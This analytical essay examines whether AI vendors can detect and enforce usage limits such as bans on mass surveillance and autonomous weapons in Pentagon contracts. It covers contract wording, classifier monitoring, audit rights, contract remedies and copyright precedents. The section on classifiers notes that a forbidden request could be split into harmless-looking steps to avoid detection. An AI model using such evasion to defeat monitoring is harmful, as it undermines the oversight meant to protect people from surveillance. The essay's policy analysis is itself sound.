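This is close to what the negotiators were arguing about. thezvi, drawing partly on private sources, reports that in the last days of talks with Anthropic the Pentagon was willing to compromise on other points but insisted on analyzing large amounts of third-party and public data on Americans. Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth in July that the Pentagon regularly acquires large commercial datasets containing Americans' personal data, and asked whether it used AI to analyze them. Astral Codex Ten concludes that such analysis is largely legal, except for some phone location data after a 2018 Supreme Court ruling. The discussion here assumes that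 the exception does not apply.

Anthropic's exception, as Amodei described it, forbids the search. The Pentagon could argue that analyzing records it already owns isn't "surveillance", or that a single search isn't "mass", but it could not win just by showing that the search was legal. Anthropic would have to prove that the analyst used Claude this way, that the records covered a large number of Americans, and that the contract's wording includes such a search. It would not have to prove that anyone broke the law, or that the analyst meant to monitor Americans, unless the actual clause contains a qualifier that Anthropic has not disclosed.

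OpenAI's February wording probably permits the search. Purchased records may not count as "private information", and the purpose is lawful. To show a breach, OpenAI would have to show that the search violated the Fourth Amendment or another named authority, and under the example's assumptions it violated none of them.

The March wording is harder to interpret. On an ordinary reading it forbids the search, since it mentions commercially acquired data. Carson tested the language by imagining how an "evil" Pentagon general counsel would get around it. The contract mentions FISA, which in Carson's account defines surveillance in terms of intercepting communications, so the counsel could argue that analyzing purchased data is not surveillance. The counsel could also argue that "tracking" and "monitoring" suggest following someone over time, so a one-off search is neither. One of Carson's examples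 of such a search was asking who in Tulsa had a Samsung phone near 41st Street on 2 March.

OpenAI would have a good answer to the first argument. If using purchased data could never be surveillance, the two sides would have had little reason to mention purchased data. The argument about one-off searches is harder to rebut. OpenAI would also have to prove intent, which a lawyer Howard consulted considered harder to prove than recklessness or negligence. The Pentagon could say that the analyst was looking for a foreign suspect and that the Americans in the results were incidental.

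Under all three versions, the analyst and the Pentagon's lawyers are the first to decide what the restriction forbids. The vendor may not hear of the search until it is over, if at all, although OpenAI's technical controls could change that. Tillipman calls the government "the first and often only interpreter in the moment". If a dispute reached a court, the judge would not have to accept either side's reading. Anthropic could rely on the contract's wording, while OpenAI might first have to show that the government had misread surveillance law.

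### The "minimal refusal rates" document

If a model refuses an analyst's request for a search, it prevents the search however lawyers interpret the contract. A vendor that promised to make refusals rare would therefore give up much of its practical control. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes a document that contains such a promise, though OpenAI denies having made it.

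The government released a document labeled P00003, an expanded version of OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement, in The Intercept's lawsuit over the AI contracts. The listed work includes testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate paper, signed by both sides on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded P00003, but it does not establish whether that version contained the phrase about refusal rates.

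OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the company had never agreed to the language. He said the document was an earlier Pentagon draft, and that the Pentagon removed the phrase after OpenAI rejected it. But The Intercept had asked only for final, executed contracts, and none of the papers it received is marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the reporters to disregard the confirmation. Days later, the lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date. The Intercept had not received it when it published its article in September.

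A Pentagon spokesperson later said that the phrase did not appear in "any active" contract with OpenAI. This statement is narrower than OpenAI's denial, since it leaves open whether an earlier agreement contained the phrase. The agreement of 27 February has a section with the same heading, but the government redacted all of the section's text.

There is good evidence that the Pentagon wanted the language, because OpenAI itself says the Pentagon proposed it. It remains unclear whether OpenAI ever accepted the language or what it would have required. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, thinks it probably meant few or no safeguards. It could also have meant fewer mistaken refusals of legitimate work, like those Claude gave the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

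### What the published excerpts leave out

The meaning of a disputed sentence can depend on a definition or a ranking of clauses elsewhere in the contract. Carson's first argument fails if OpenAI's agreement defines "surveillance" to include analyzing purchased data, but becomes much stronger if the agreement adopts the definition in FISA. Another clause might fix "applicable law" as the law at the date of signing, which Mulligan says OpenAI intended. Lawyers generally let specific terms prevail over general ones, which favors OpenAI's restrictions over "all lawful purposes", but the contract may set its own order of precedence. It may also settle whether OpenAI's controls can block a lawful request, which Tillipman says the published language leaves open.

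The type of agreement also matters, and Tillipman complained in March that OpenAI had not disclosed it. The award record on HigherGov lists the 2025 prototype deal, which the February document amends, as an other transaction agreement. Such agreements have few default terms to fill gaps, so the unpublished pages matter more.

OpenAI chose which passages to publish, presumably ones that helped its case. When The Intercept (2026) asked in March for specific contract language, the company did not provide it. Bullock noted that a defense contractor may not be free to publish its whole contract and that Anthropic had not published its own either. Outsiders are therefore comparing selected sentences from OpenAI's agreement with Anthropic's description of the exceptions it wanted, which may also have had qualifiers.

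In July Warren asked Hegseth for the full terms of the agreements with OpenAI and seven other companies. She also asked whether OpenAI's terms had changed between 28 February and 1 May, and whether any of the eight agreements allowed incidental surveillance.

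## Whether a vendor may check use after delivery

To check whether an agency is following a usage restriction, a vendor needs permission to look and a practical way to see how the model is used, and it may have only one of these. A license might give the vendor the right to inspect records on a network its staff cannot enter. Or the vendor might run the model and store every prompt on its own servers, under a contract that forbids its staff to read them.

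### Audit clauses in software licenses

Business software licenses often contain an audit right, which lets the vendor inspect the customer's records or systems to check whether the customer is following the terms. Vendors mostly use it to collect money. They ask for a list of installations or user accounts, compare it with the number of licenses bought, and bill for the difference. The list of activations that CiyaSoft wanted from the Army was a simple version of this.

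Federal rules appear to allow a vendor to audit an agency's use after delivery. GSA's *552.212-4 Contract Terms and Conditions* (2023) covers commercial products that agencies buy through GSA contracts, and the June 2026 edition of GSA's acquisition manual still includes it. One paragraph deals with any license clause "permitting the commercial supplier or licensor to audit the end user's compliance". If an audit reveals a discrepancy, the vendor may charge the agency for it. If the agency challenges the charge through the contract's disputes process, it owes nothing until that process ends. The vendor pays for any audit it requests, "without reimbursement by the Government".

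GSA could have deleted audit clauses, but it only amends them. In the same document, it deletes license terms that would put the government under a state's law or send disputes to a court the vendor chooses. A vendor can fairly argue that GSA sees nothing improper in a supplier auditing an agency.

However, the paragraph only adjusts an audit right that the license already contains. A vendor that left this right out of its license cannot easily add it later, because both sides must agree to any license change that alters the government's rights or obligations, and requiring the government to open its records to the vendor would be such a change. The GSA terms also don't govern other transaction agreements like Anthropic's and OpenAI's, under which a vendor has only the audit rights it negotiated.

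### Counting copies and inspecting purposes

GSA wrote these terms into its regulations to save time. In the Federal Register (2018), it said it expected to review about 600 commercial license agreements a year, and that standard terms that conflict with federal law took 2.7 hours of a contracting officer's time and 0.9 hours of a lawyer's per agreement. Two respondents commented on the proposal, and neither raised the scope of audits. The only change GSA reported to the audit paragraph corrected a typographical error. Nobody seems to have considered a supplier that wanted to know why an agency had used its product.

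A vendor could still try to use the paragraph that way. It covers audits of compliance with the whole license, which includes a ban on mass surveillance if the vendor's usage policy is part of the license and contains one. A court might accept that reading. But the only consequence the paragraph provides for is a charge, which is easy to apply to extra copies and hard to apply to surveillance searches, because they have no set price. An agency that paid for 20 copies and installed 30 owes the price of ten. The Bitmanagement case, over a graphics program on Navy computers, was also about the number of copies.

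Checking use also requires very different evidence from counting copies. To count copies, an auditor needs the names of machines and some dates, which reveal little about anyone's work. To find out whether an analyst used a model for mass surveillance, the auditor needs the prompts, the answers, the data the analyst attached, and probably an explanation of the project. The earlier request for a list of everyone who visited certain mosques and later traveled to New York could refer to a file on 200 foreign suspects or one on a million Americans, and the auditor would have to open the file to find out. For autonomous weapons, the auditor must find out whether a person decided to fire. If the model's records don't show this, the auditor would need the weapon's records or an interview with its crew.

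In an audit of this kind, a supplier inspects military or intelligence work, and the Pentagon has good reasons to refuse. The records could reveal targets, sources and gaps in what the military knows. According to Fox News, the Pentagon insisted that AI companies allow every lawful military use without company oversight or approval. In *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift*, the journalist Albergotti (2026) makes a comparison that favors the Pentagon. The maker of a fighter jet might warn that the plane becomes unreliable above a certain G-force, but it doesn't ask for a guarantee that no pilot will exceed that limit.

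The comparison is a stronger argument against a vendor asking for a restriction than against a vendor checking compliance with one. Once the Pentagon has agreed in writing to a restriction, the vendor has an ordinary interest in whether the Pentagon is following it. The Pentagon can still reasonably object to how much the vendor would have to read to find out.

### What a security clearance adds

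A facility clearance allows a company to do classified work, and a personal clearance makes an employee eligible to receive classified information up to a certain level. Neither is enough to see a particular document. An official must also decide that the person has a "need to know", meaning that they need the information for an authorized government purpose. An engineer repairing a model that misreads satellite images will probably qualify to see some of the images. A colleague who wants to check whether the images supported a forbidden operation is pursuing the company's interest, and an official could refuse the request without breaking any rule.

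Anthropic had a Top Secret facility clearance but could not read the Pentagon's prompts. A vendor's right to inspect what an agency uses its model for would be usable only if the agency agreed in the contract that checking compliance is a valid reason for access. The contract would also have to name the records and settle what a cleared auditor may tell colleagues without clearance. The passages OpenAI has published from its Pentagon agreement contain no such terms.

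### Five ways of seeing

Without such a right, a vendor depends on whatever it can observe or find out. It has five main options on a classified network.

| Means | Who sees | What they see | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage records | Whoever runs the system, which may be the agency, a cloud company, an integrator or the vendor | Prompts and answers, but often not the purpose | Afterwards, if somebody looks |
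| Automated classifiers | Whoever receives the alerts | Single requests that look forbidden | Within seconds |
| Cleared staff on site | A few of the vendor's employees | The projects they help with | During the work |
| Questions through an integrator | The integrator, which decides what to pass on | What the agency has told it or its own software records | Usually after the event |
| Outside disclosure | Journalists, Congress and the public | Isolated episodes | Weeks to years later |

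### Usage records and Claude Gov's risk scores

Claude was available for classified work through Amazon's Top Secret Cloud and Palantir's AI platform, according to Albergotti. Any usage records would have stayed with the Pentagon or its contractors, where Anthropic could not see them.

Anthropic also could not access the risk scores that Claude Gov recorded, so it could not use them to check compliance with its terms. Presumably the Pentagon or a contractor could read them, and an official looking for misuse might have started with the highest scores.

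Full access to the prompts would have helped, but only partly. People at Palantir told Albergotti that language models usually make up about 10 to 20 percent of a customized Palantir application. The company often uses them to make a program easier to operate or for particular data-mining tasks. Anthropic might therefore have seen a request to summarize records on 40 people without learning how the rest of the application had chosen them.

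### What a classifier would find in a million prompts

A classifier is a program that reads each request and estimates whether it belongs to a forbidden category. It can block the request or flag it for someone to review. OpenAI says it runs and updates classifiers in its classified Pentagon deployment.

The difficulty is that forbidden requests are probably rare. Suppose a military system receives a million prompts a day. That figure is plausible, since Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that the Pentagon intends GenAI.mil for more than 3 million people. Suppose also that ten of the million prompts are forbidden, and that the classifier catches 99% of forbidden prompts and wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate ones. These rates are invented for illustration.

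- Forbidden prompts flagged: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- Legitimate prompts flagged: 999,990 × 0.001 = about 1,000
- Share of flags that are real: 9.9 ÷ 1,009.9 = about 1%

The classifier in this example misses only one forbidden prompt every ten days, but about 99 of every 100 flags are false alarms. For half the flags to be real, it could wrongly flag no more than one legitimate prompt in 100,000, instead of one in 1,000.

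If the classifier blocks what it flags, it stops about 1,000 legitimate military requests a day. Emil Michael described his fear of such a refusal on a podcast in March (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*). He had imagined that in the next operation "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened", leaving troops at risk. If the classifier only flags, the model has already answered the forbidden request by the time anyone reads the alert. Reading the day's flags at five minutes each would take about 84 hours, enough work for ten or eleven full-time reviewers every day, including weekends.

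A larger share of flags is correct when the abuse is on a large scale. If an automated program sends 10,000 forbidden prompts a day, the classifier flags 9,900 of them and about 990 legitimate ones, so roughly ten flags in eleven are correct. The forbidden prompts would probably also come from a handful of accounts, making them easier to spot. Classifiers are therefore better at catching a program that goes through people's messages one at a time than at catching a single search of an enormous database, which might take only one prompt. Both examples assume that the classifier can recognize a forbidden prompt from its wording. The mosque request might look harmless, and a user who knew about the classifier could split it into several harmless-looking steps.

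Somebody then has to review the flagged prompts, and on a classified network there is no obvious candidate. The same reviewer might see one prompt about a submarine's route and another about an informant. Few officials have such a broad need to know, and a vendor's employees are even less likely to have one.

If the Pentagon's own staff read the flags, the vendor has to trust its customer to report itself. If the vendor's cleared staff read them, they look at about 1,000 pieces of lawful military work a day to find ten that break the terms. That gives the Pentagon a serious reason to refuse the vendor access, in addition to its argument that such access is itself a security risk.

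Giving the vendor only the daily total wouldn't solve the problem either. If the false alarms are independent, their number will typically vary by about 30 from one day to the next by chance, and ten real cases would be too few to notice within that variation. Some proposals try to avoid the choice by having the customer keep the records for a third party to inspect.

### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

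OpenAI describes the most ambitious arrangement. It claims "full discretion" over the safety stack it runs in the cloud, and says this will let it check for itself whether the Pentagon keeps the terms. It also criticizes competing AI companies for removing safeguards from national security work and relying mainly on usage policies. Judge Lin's findings about Claude Gov support part of that criticism, since Anthropic's restrictions on Pentagon work were purely contractual. Anthropic's Amodei criticized his competitor in turn, calling OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memorandum that The Information published and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes.

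OpenAI's claim is plausible but depends on details the company hasn't published. A classifier can run without the company receiving its results, as with Claude Gov's risk scores. In its post, OpenAI did not explain who reads the alerts, what clearances they hold, or whether they can see the prompt behind an alert. The redacted "System Oversight" section of the February contract amendment may answer these questions, but its heading could refer to rules for either OpenAI's monitoring or the Pentagon's own supervision of the system.

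Integrators are another uncertainty. According to Vincent, Michael told reporters in September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved off Anthropic's models months earlier, and that Maven users who had seen newer versions of ChatGPT liked them "a lot better". So OpenAI's models seem to be running in the same Palantir product that Claude did. OpenAI's post does not mention integrators. If Maven sends its requests to a cloud where OpenAI's classifiers run, OpenAI may be able to check each one, but the requests might arrive under Palantir's name without identifying the analyst or project.

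Google reached its agreement with the Pentagon for classified work in April 2026. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* attributes the terms to The Information, which relied on a person familiar with the matter. The Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Joins OpenAI, xAI for a Classified AI Deal with Pentagon*, the agreement says the system is "not intended for", and "should not" be used for, mass surveillance inside the United States or autonomous weapons that lack proper human supervision. Google gets no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions, and it must adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

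Having no veto would not by itself stop Google from checking use, since a company can receive usage records without any power to act on them. The duty to adjust filters weakens Google's ability to check more, because the customer can ask Google to loosen the software that would reveal a breach. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) contrasts this duty with the full discretion OpenAI claims. It also quotes Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, who complained that Google "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

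Michael said in March that he wanted to give every AI company "the same exact terms". If the reports about Google are right, either the Pentagon didn't give companies the same terms on safety filters, or OpenAI has less discretion than its post suggests.

The contract papers the government has released so far do not establish whether a vendor may check use after delivery. The Intercept found no oversight section in the documents from Google and xAI, but at publication it was still waiting for those companies' agreements on classified networks, where such a section would most likely appear. The only classified agreement in the set was OpenAI's.

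### Cleared staff on site

An engineer who works alongside the users can learn things that a classifier cannot detect. Someone who helps a military command connect a model to purchased location data will probably hear what the data is for. OpenAI says that its cleared engineers will help the government on site and that cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop". The Intercept reports that OpenAI's February contract amendment allows the engineers to work in combatant commands (the military's main operational headquarters) and in other "warfighting support settings".

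The amendment, however, says these people are there to help government employees install and use the system. They see the projects they are asked to help with, so an office that planned to break the terms could avoid asking. They also depend on the customer for access to the building, and their employer wants the customer to be satisfied. An honest engineer could still notice a breach, but OpenAI shouldn't rely on this as a method of inspection.

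An engineer who noticed misuse might have trouble telling anybody, because describing a classified project to an executive without the right clearance could be a crime. On 25 March 2026, Mark Warner and five other senators wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and xAI to ask whether cleared staff had a way to alert uncleared company leaders to possible misuse, and requested documents to prove it (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). They also asked what the companies did to make their products auditable, when the companies would inform Congress of unlawful or unethical use, and whether any contract limited their freedom to do so.

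A fairly modest arrangement might work for company leaders who lack security clearances. An engineer could tell a cleared lawyer at the company, who could tell the chief executive that a serious problem exists without describing it. The chief executive would then have to decide whether to confront the Pentagon over something they were not allowed to know.

### Questions through an integrator

A developer whose model is built into another company's product can ask that company how the customer is using it. Sometimes the company asks the developer about a use first. Albergotti reports that in 2025, contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies asked Anthropic for exceptions for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic learned of these proposed uses in advance, which the other means of checking don't reliably allow, but only because the contractors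 chose to ask.

The best-known case of Anthropic asking how Claude had been used went badly. In early January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Claude was on the screens of officials monitoring the raid, although Albergotti believes it played no meaningful part in the capture. Soon afterwards, Palantir held one of its regular check-ins with Anthropic, and what happened at that meeting is disputed.

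In the Pentagon's account, which a senior official gave Albergotti, someone from Anthropic discussed the raid with a senior Palantir executive. The executive concluded that Anthropic disapproved, worried that the company might resist the use of its technology in such operations, and told the Pentagon. An official gave Axios a similar version in *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), saying that an Anthropic executive had asked whether Claude was used in the raid. Two days earlier, in Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026), another official had said the question caused "real concerns" because it implied that Anthropic "might not approve if it was".

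Anthropic called this account false. A spokesperson said the company had not discussed the use of Claude for specific operations with the Pentagon, or with Palantir or any other partner, "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters". Hegseth brought up the incident when he met Amodei on 24 February. According to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), Amodei denied that Anthropic had raised concerns or had talked to Palantir about the raid beyond standard operating conversations.

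These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic's denial does not rule out a technical question about the raid, such as whether Claude had worked properly, and a Palantir executive could have mistaken that for disapproval. The Pentagon's version may be accurate, but it is weak evidence of what Anthropic thought because it comes from anonymous officials relaying one person's impression of a conversation.

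Michael recalled on the podcast that he had taken the matter to Hegseth and that it was a "whoa moment" for the Pentagon's leaders, who realized how much they depended on one supplier. By mid-February, an official had told Fox News that the department might require all its vendors and contractors to certify that they used no Anthropic models.

In the March memorandum that justified the supply-chain risk designation, Michael wrote that Anthropic's leaders had "questioned the use of their technology" in systems where their terms clearly permitted it. He later said in a sworn declaration that he was referring to a comment an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a software vendor. Judge Lin did not name the operation or the vendor, but her description fits the Maduro raid and Palantir.

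She was not persuaded that the comment showed much. It was unclear from the government's record whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, the legality or morality of the operation, or something else. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to it. Her view may not be final. According to Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit upheld the parallel designation, and an appeal in the Ninth Circuit was still open in October.

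The best argument for the Pentagon's reaction is that Anthropic's terms allowed the use, so the company had no compliance reason to ask and officials could suspect that it wanted a say in operations. But Anthropic couldn't see how the military was using Claude, so it couldn't know whether a use was permitted until it found out what the use was. Asking Palantir was one of the few ways to do that.

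The Pentagon also seems to have feared that questions after an operation would turn into a demand for approval beforehand. Officials linked the Maduro incident to a discussion of missile defense, in which they said Amodei was asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a missile. According to an official quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Amodei's reply amounted to "You could call us and we'd work it out". Anthropic called that account "patently false" and said it had agreed to let the Pentagon use Claude for missile defense. If Amodei did say that, the Pentagon was right to be alarmed, because the military can't wait for a supplier's approval during a missile attack. That concern doesn't apply to a question asked at a routine meeting after a raid, because it doesn't delay the operation.

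Any developer that now wants to ask an integrator a question has to consider how the Pentagon will take it when the integrator passes it on. The developer could protect itself by writing the questions into its contract in advance, for example as a standard quarterly form covering every type of use. A request sent every quarter, regardless of the news, is harder to interpret as disapproval of one operation.

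### Outside disclosure

If a vendor has no other way to learn how its model was used, it can still rely on news reports, as the public does. According to The Intercept, The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had used Anthropic's technology in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. Outsiders learned more from that report than from any vendor. But helping to identify targets may be compatible with a ban on lethal autonomous warfare if a person makes the final decision, and news reports seldom include the prompts or chain of command needed to determine whether the use complied.

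Open-records requests have produced contracts rather than records of use, and even the contracts have been unreliable. The Pentagon released a paper about "minimal refusal rates" and later disowned it. One of Michael's assistants promised The Intercept he would explain fully how the mistake had happened, but then stopped answering the reporters' messages.

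## What a vendor can do about a breach

A vendor that can prove an agency broke a usage restriction can claim money under an ordinary procurement contract, and may be able to stop work if the breach is serious enough. It usually cannot get a court to order the agency to stop the prohibited use. Tillipman describes enforcement in federal contracting as "primarily reactive, not preventive".

### Claims under the Contract Disputes Act

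The vendor first sends a written claim to the contracting officer, who works for the agency that broke the term. Under the Contract Disputes Act, part of the U.S. Code's *Title 41—Public Contracts*, the vendor has six years to file. If the claim is for more than $100,000, someone with authority to bind the company must certify that it is made in good faith, that the company believes the government owes the amount claimed, and that the supporting data are accurate and complete to the company's knowledge.

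Certifying a claim is difficult for an AI company that cannot see how its customer uses the model. Its only evidence might be one leaked document, with no record of how many searches the agency ran. The Act penalizes an unsupported claim only if the contractor committed fraud or meant to mislead, so the company would not be penalized for an honest estimate. But an estimate without evidence may not recover much, as CiyaSoft found when it estimated 3,700 illicit copies.

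The contracting officer has 60 days to decide, but on a larger claim may instead use that time to set a later date for the decision. If the officer misses the deadline, the Act treats the claim as denied, and the vendor can appeal or sue. Once the vendor receives a decision, it has 90 days to appeal to a board of contract appeals or 12 months to sue in the Court of Federal Claims. If it does neither, the decision is final.

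The vendor's usual remedy is money. GSA's terms for commercial products allow an injunction (a court order to do something or stop doing it) against the government only where a statute explicitly provides for one. The vendor can also ask for a ruling on what the restriction means, because the standard disputes clause counts a request to interpret the contract as a claim. The ruling carries no penalty, but officials would find it hard to keep defending a use that a board had found to be a breach.

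### Why harm to other people may bring the vendor little

In the earlier example, an analyst searches a million Americans' location records for people who visited certain mosques. If the search breaks the vendor's terms, the people it identifies have a serious grievance, but they did not sign the contract. The vendor did sign it, but contract damages compensate the vendor only for its own losses, and it has lost nothing on the sale because the Pentagon has already paid for the prompt.

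The vendor's best argument for a larger sum would be that the breach lost it customers. That could happen, since a user boycott helped push Claude to the top of Apple's App Store after OpenAI announced its Pentagon agreement, according to Tillipman. But the vendor would have to show that customers left because of the breach, and not because it worked for the Pentagon at all. Customers wouldn't leave over a breach that stayed secret. Courts also often treat profits lost on a company's other business as too remote from the contract.

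The two sides could try to agree in advance on what the government would pay for a forbidden use. GSA's terms strike out any license clause that requires the government to pay future fees or penalties in violation of the Anti-Deficiency Act, so an open-ended penalty would probably be struck out. A fixed sum within the agency's budget might be allowed, but few agencies would have a reason to offer one.

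### Stopping work during a dispute

The vendor generally has to keep working while its claim is pending. This duty comes from the contract. The Contract Disputes Act lets agencies include it, and nearly all of them do. The standard clause, which LexBlog quotes, requires the contractor to "proceed diligently with performance" until the dispute ends. According to Cohen Seglias' *Duty to Diligently Proceed with Performance*, the law generally treats a contractor that refuses the contracting officer's directions in the meantime as having abandoned the contract. Mondaq's *The Duty to Perform During Disputes* lists termination for default, bad performance reviews and debarment (exclusion from federal contracts) among the possible consequences.

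The rule has a good justification. A shipyard shouldn't be able to stop work on a warship because of an unpaid invoice, and the Pentagon can make the same argument about a model that troops use to track incoming missiles. But when the dispute is about a forbidden use, the rule lets that use continue until the dispute ends.

An exception applies if the government commits a material breach, meaning one serious enough to defeat much of the contract's purpose. Spriggs Law Group's *The Contractor's Right to Stop Work* (2023) quotes the Federal Circuit's rule that the other party then "has the right to discontinue" its work. Judges consider, among other things, whether the government is likely to fix the breach and whether it has acted in good faith. An agency that disciplined an analyst for one forbidden search would probably not have committed a material breach, but an agency that repeated the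 search every week after receiving a complaint might have.

The successful cases concern contractors' costs and revenues. The Civilian Board of Contract Appeals let the builder Kiewit-Turner stop work on a hospital because the Department of Veterans Affairs had failed to supply a design that fitted the agreed price. TELFA, a law-firm network, calls that result "unusual in government contracting". Crowell & Moring's *ASBCA Declares Material Breach, Allows Contractor To Stop Work* describes a case in which the Air Force had let callers use calling cards to avoid a phone contractor's long-distance charges, significantly reducing the contractor's revenue.

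An AI vendor would have to claim a different kind of loss by arguing that it would never have sold the model without the restriction. Anthropic could cite its statement to the court, quoted in Judge Lin's August ruling, that giving up its limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". A company that had signed an "any lawful use" clause would find this argument harder to make.

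A vendor can lose the exception by waiting too long to object. A contractor that knows of a material breach and keeps working without protest waives the breach, according to Spriggs Law Group (2022). Kiewit-Turner avoided a waiver by continuing under specific written protest, as Mondaq's *Government's Bad Faith Material Breach Justifies Work Stoppage* explains. A vendor should therefore object in writing as soon as it learns of a forbidden use, even if it keeps the service running.

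If the vendor stops work over the government's breach, it risks a judge later deciding that the breach was not material, in which case the vendor itself has broken the contract. In *Vanguard*, a case about an unfinished roof, the Court of Federal Claims held that a contractor may stop only if "warranted under the particular facts", according to Troutman's *Contractors' Duty to Continue Performance May Be Excused*.

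GSA's commercial terms make it riskier for a vendor to stop work over a breach. The supplier may not "unilaterally revoke, terminate or suspend any rights" except as the contract allows. If it believes the agency is in breach, it must seek a remedy under the Contract Disputes Act or another federal statute "while continuing performance". A vendor could argue that it may still stop work after a material breach, but the clause refers to breach in general and doesn't mention an exception.

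The wording allows a narrower response than shutting off the whole service, which suspends all of the agency's rights. If a license forbids mass surveillance, the agency never received the right to use the model for it, so a classifier that blocks a surveillance request suspends none of those rights. The vendor would still have to judge correctly which requests the restriction covers.

### Ending the contract

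OpenAI appears to be relying on termination. It wrote in February that if the Pentagon broke its terms, "as with any contract, we could terminate it". Few ordinary federal contracts let a vendor terminate that easily. OpenAI did not say what type of agreement it had signed when it announced the deal. If it is an other transaction agreement, like the company's 2025 prototype deal, it may give OpenAI a better right to terminate, but as Tillipman observed in Washington Technology, that depends on notice, cure and dispute provisions that OpenAI has not disclosed. A cure period, for example, might let the Pentagon run a forbidden search, promise not to repeat it, and keep the contract.

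Terminating the contract over one command's surveillance project would also withdraw the model from everyone who uses it for translation or logistics, and the vendor would lose the revenue. Officials may doubt that the vendor would do this. A right to suspend one project or account would be more credible, because using it would disrupt less of the government's work and lose the vendor less revenue.

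Termination might change nothing in practice for a model already installed on a classified network. Anthropic could not shut down the Pentagon's and its contractors' copies of Claude. If they had kept using those copies without a license, Anthropic would probably have had only a copyright claim.

### Bitmanagement: the Navy and the tracking program

Under 28 U.S.C. 1498(b), a copyright owner can sue the federal government only in the Court of Federal Claims and only for "reasonable and entire compensation". The court cannot order the government to stop, so the government can in effect take a license without asking and pay for it later.

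The Federal Circuit's *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (2021) is the leading example for a vendor that wants to monitor use. Bitmanagement, a German company, made a program for displaying three-dimensional scenes, which Navy engineers used to view bases in virtual reality. Between 2006 and 2012, the Navy bought 119 copies through a reseller, each for one computer. Bitmanagement had no written contract with the Navy.

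Bitmanagement normally required customers to contact it for a key that worked on only one computer. The Navy could not allow this on its secure network, so the company supplied keys that worked on any machine. By 2011 the Navy was having trouble managing separate licenses, and Bitmanagement offered it three ways to track use: a written list, a check inside the program, or a server that counted users. The Navy chose the server and proposed using Flexera, a tracking program it already had. Flexera would limit how many people could use the software at once, regardless of how many computers had it installed, and its counts would show how many more licenses the Navy should buy.

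In July 2013 the Navy began installing Bitmanagement's software across its network, and it eventually put the software on more than 429,000 computers. Each copy consisted of a desktop program and a browser plugin, and Flexera never monitored the plugin. The Navy bought no more licenses. Bitmanagement sued in July 2016.

The Navy won at trial in 2019. The judge found that Bitmanagement had known about and encouraged the plan for mass installation, which amounted to an unwritten license. The Federal Circuit accepted that finding in 2021 but held that the license depended on the tracking, so it ruled against the Navy.

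The case depended on whether the requirement to count users with Flexera was a covenant or a condition. A covenant is a promise, and a customer that breaks it owes damages for breach of contract. A condition limits the permission itself, so a customer that copies the software without meeting it infringes the copyright. Courts presume that a term is a covenant unless the parties clearly intended a condition. The judges found a condition because they could see only one feasible reason for a company to let the Navy copy its product without limit for free, which was that Flexera would count the users from the start. One judge, Pauline Newman, thought the Navy had no license for the mass copying at all.

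Bitmanagement then asked for $85,913,400, or $200 for each of 429,567 copies. The trial court awarded $154,400, and the judges in the Federal Circuit's *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (2025) upheld the award. The trial court had worked out what license the two sides would have agreed on in 2013 if they had negotiated one. It settled on 597 more individual licenses at $200 each and 100 licenses for simultaneous users at $350 each:

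597 × $200 + 100 × $350 = $154,400

Bitmanagement's weak position in 2013 lowered the damages. Its revenue was falling by about half, it sold only a few licenses a year, and the Navy was one of its most important customers. The court also measured the company's loss rather than the value to the Navy of having the software on nearly half a million computers. The judge was "attracted to" the idea of compensating Bitmanagement for that convenience, but the company had never put a figure on it.

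Because the tracking had failed, the evidence of use was incomplete. The Navy had logs for only two of the three years, and those logs covered only use with its own virtual-reality platform. For the missing year, the court used the highest annual count in the logs, 224 users. The litigation had taken more than eight years (Wilson, 2025, *4 Lessons For Contractors From The Bitmanagement Saga*).

### What the case means for monitoring AI

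*Bitmanagement* gives vendors a reason to make monitoring a condition of the license. The company established infringement by showing that the Navy had copied its software while the tracking wasn't working, without having to prove that too many people had used it. A developer whose model reaches an agency through an integrator could also benefit, because a copyright owner can sue without having signed a contract with the agency. The developer should still put the condition in writing, because Bitmanagement won on what the judges called "rare circumstances".

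The condition helped Bitmanagement much less when the court set damages. Damages depended on how much the Navy had used the software, which the tracking should have recorded. A vendor is better off keeping the records itself or having someone independent of the customer keep them.

The Federal Circuit's *4DD Holdings, LLC v. United States* (2026) shows how badly a customer's self-monitoring can fail. 4DD licensed software for combining medical records to the Pentagon. The software's built-in monitoring posed a security risk on the government's networks, so the government was responsible for checking its own compliance. The government's main contractor made thousands of unauthorized copies. During negotiations with 4DD, an official ordered the deletion of all the copies at a government test center. In 2015, after the negotiations, the government paid about $1.7 million for 168 processor cores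 beyond its license. The trial court later found an excess of 290,334 cores, more than 1,700 times the number the two sides had agreed on.

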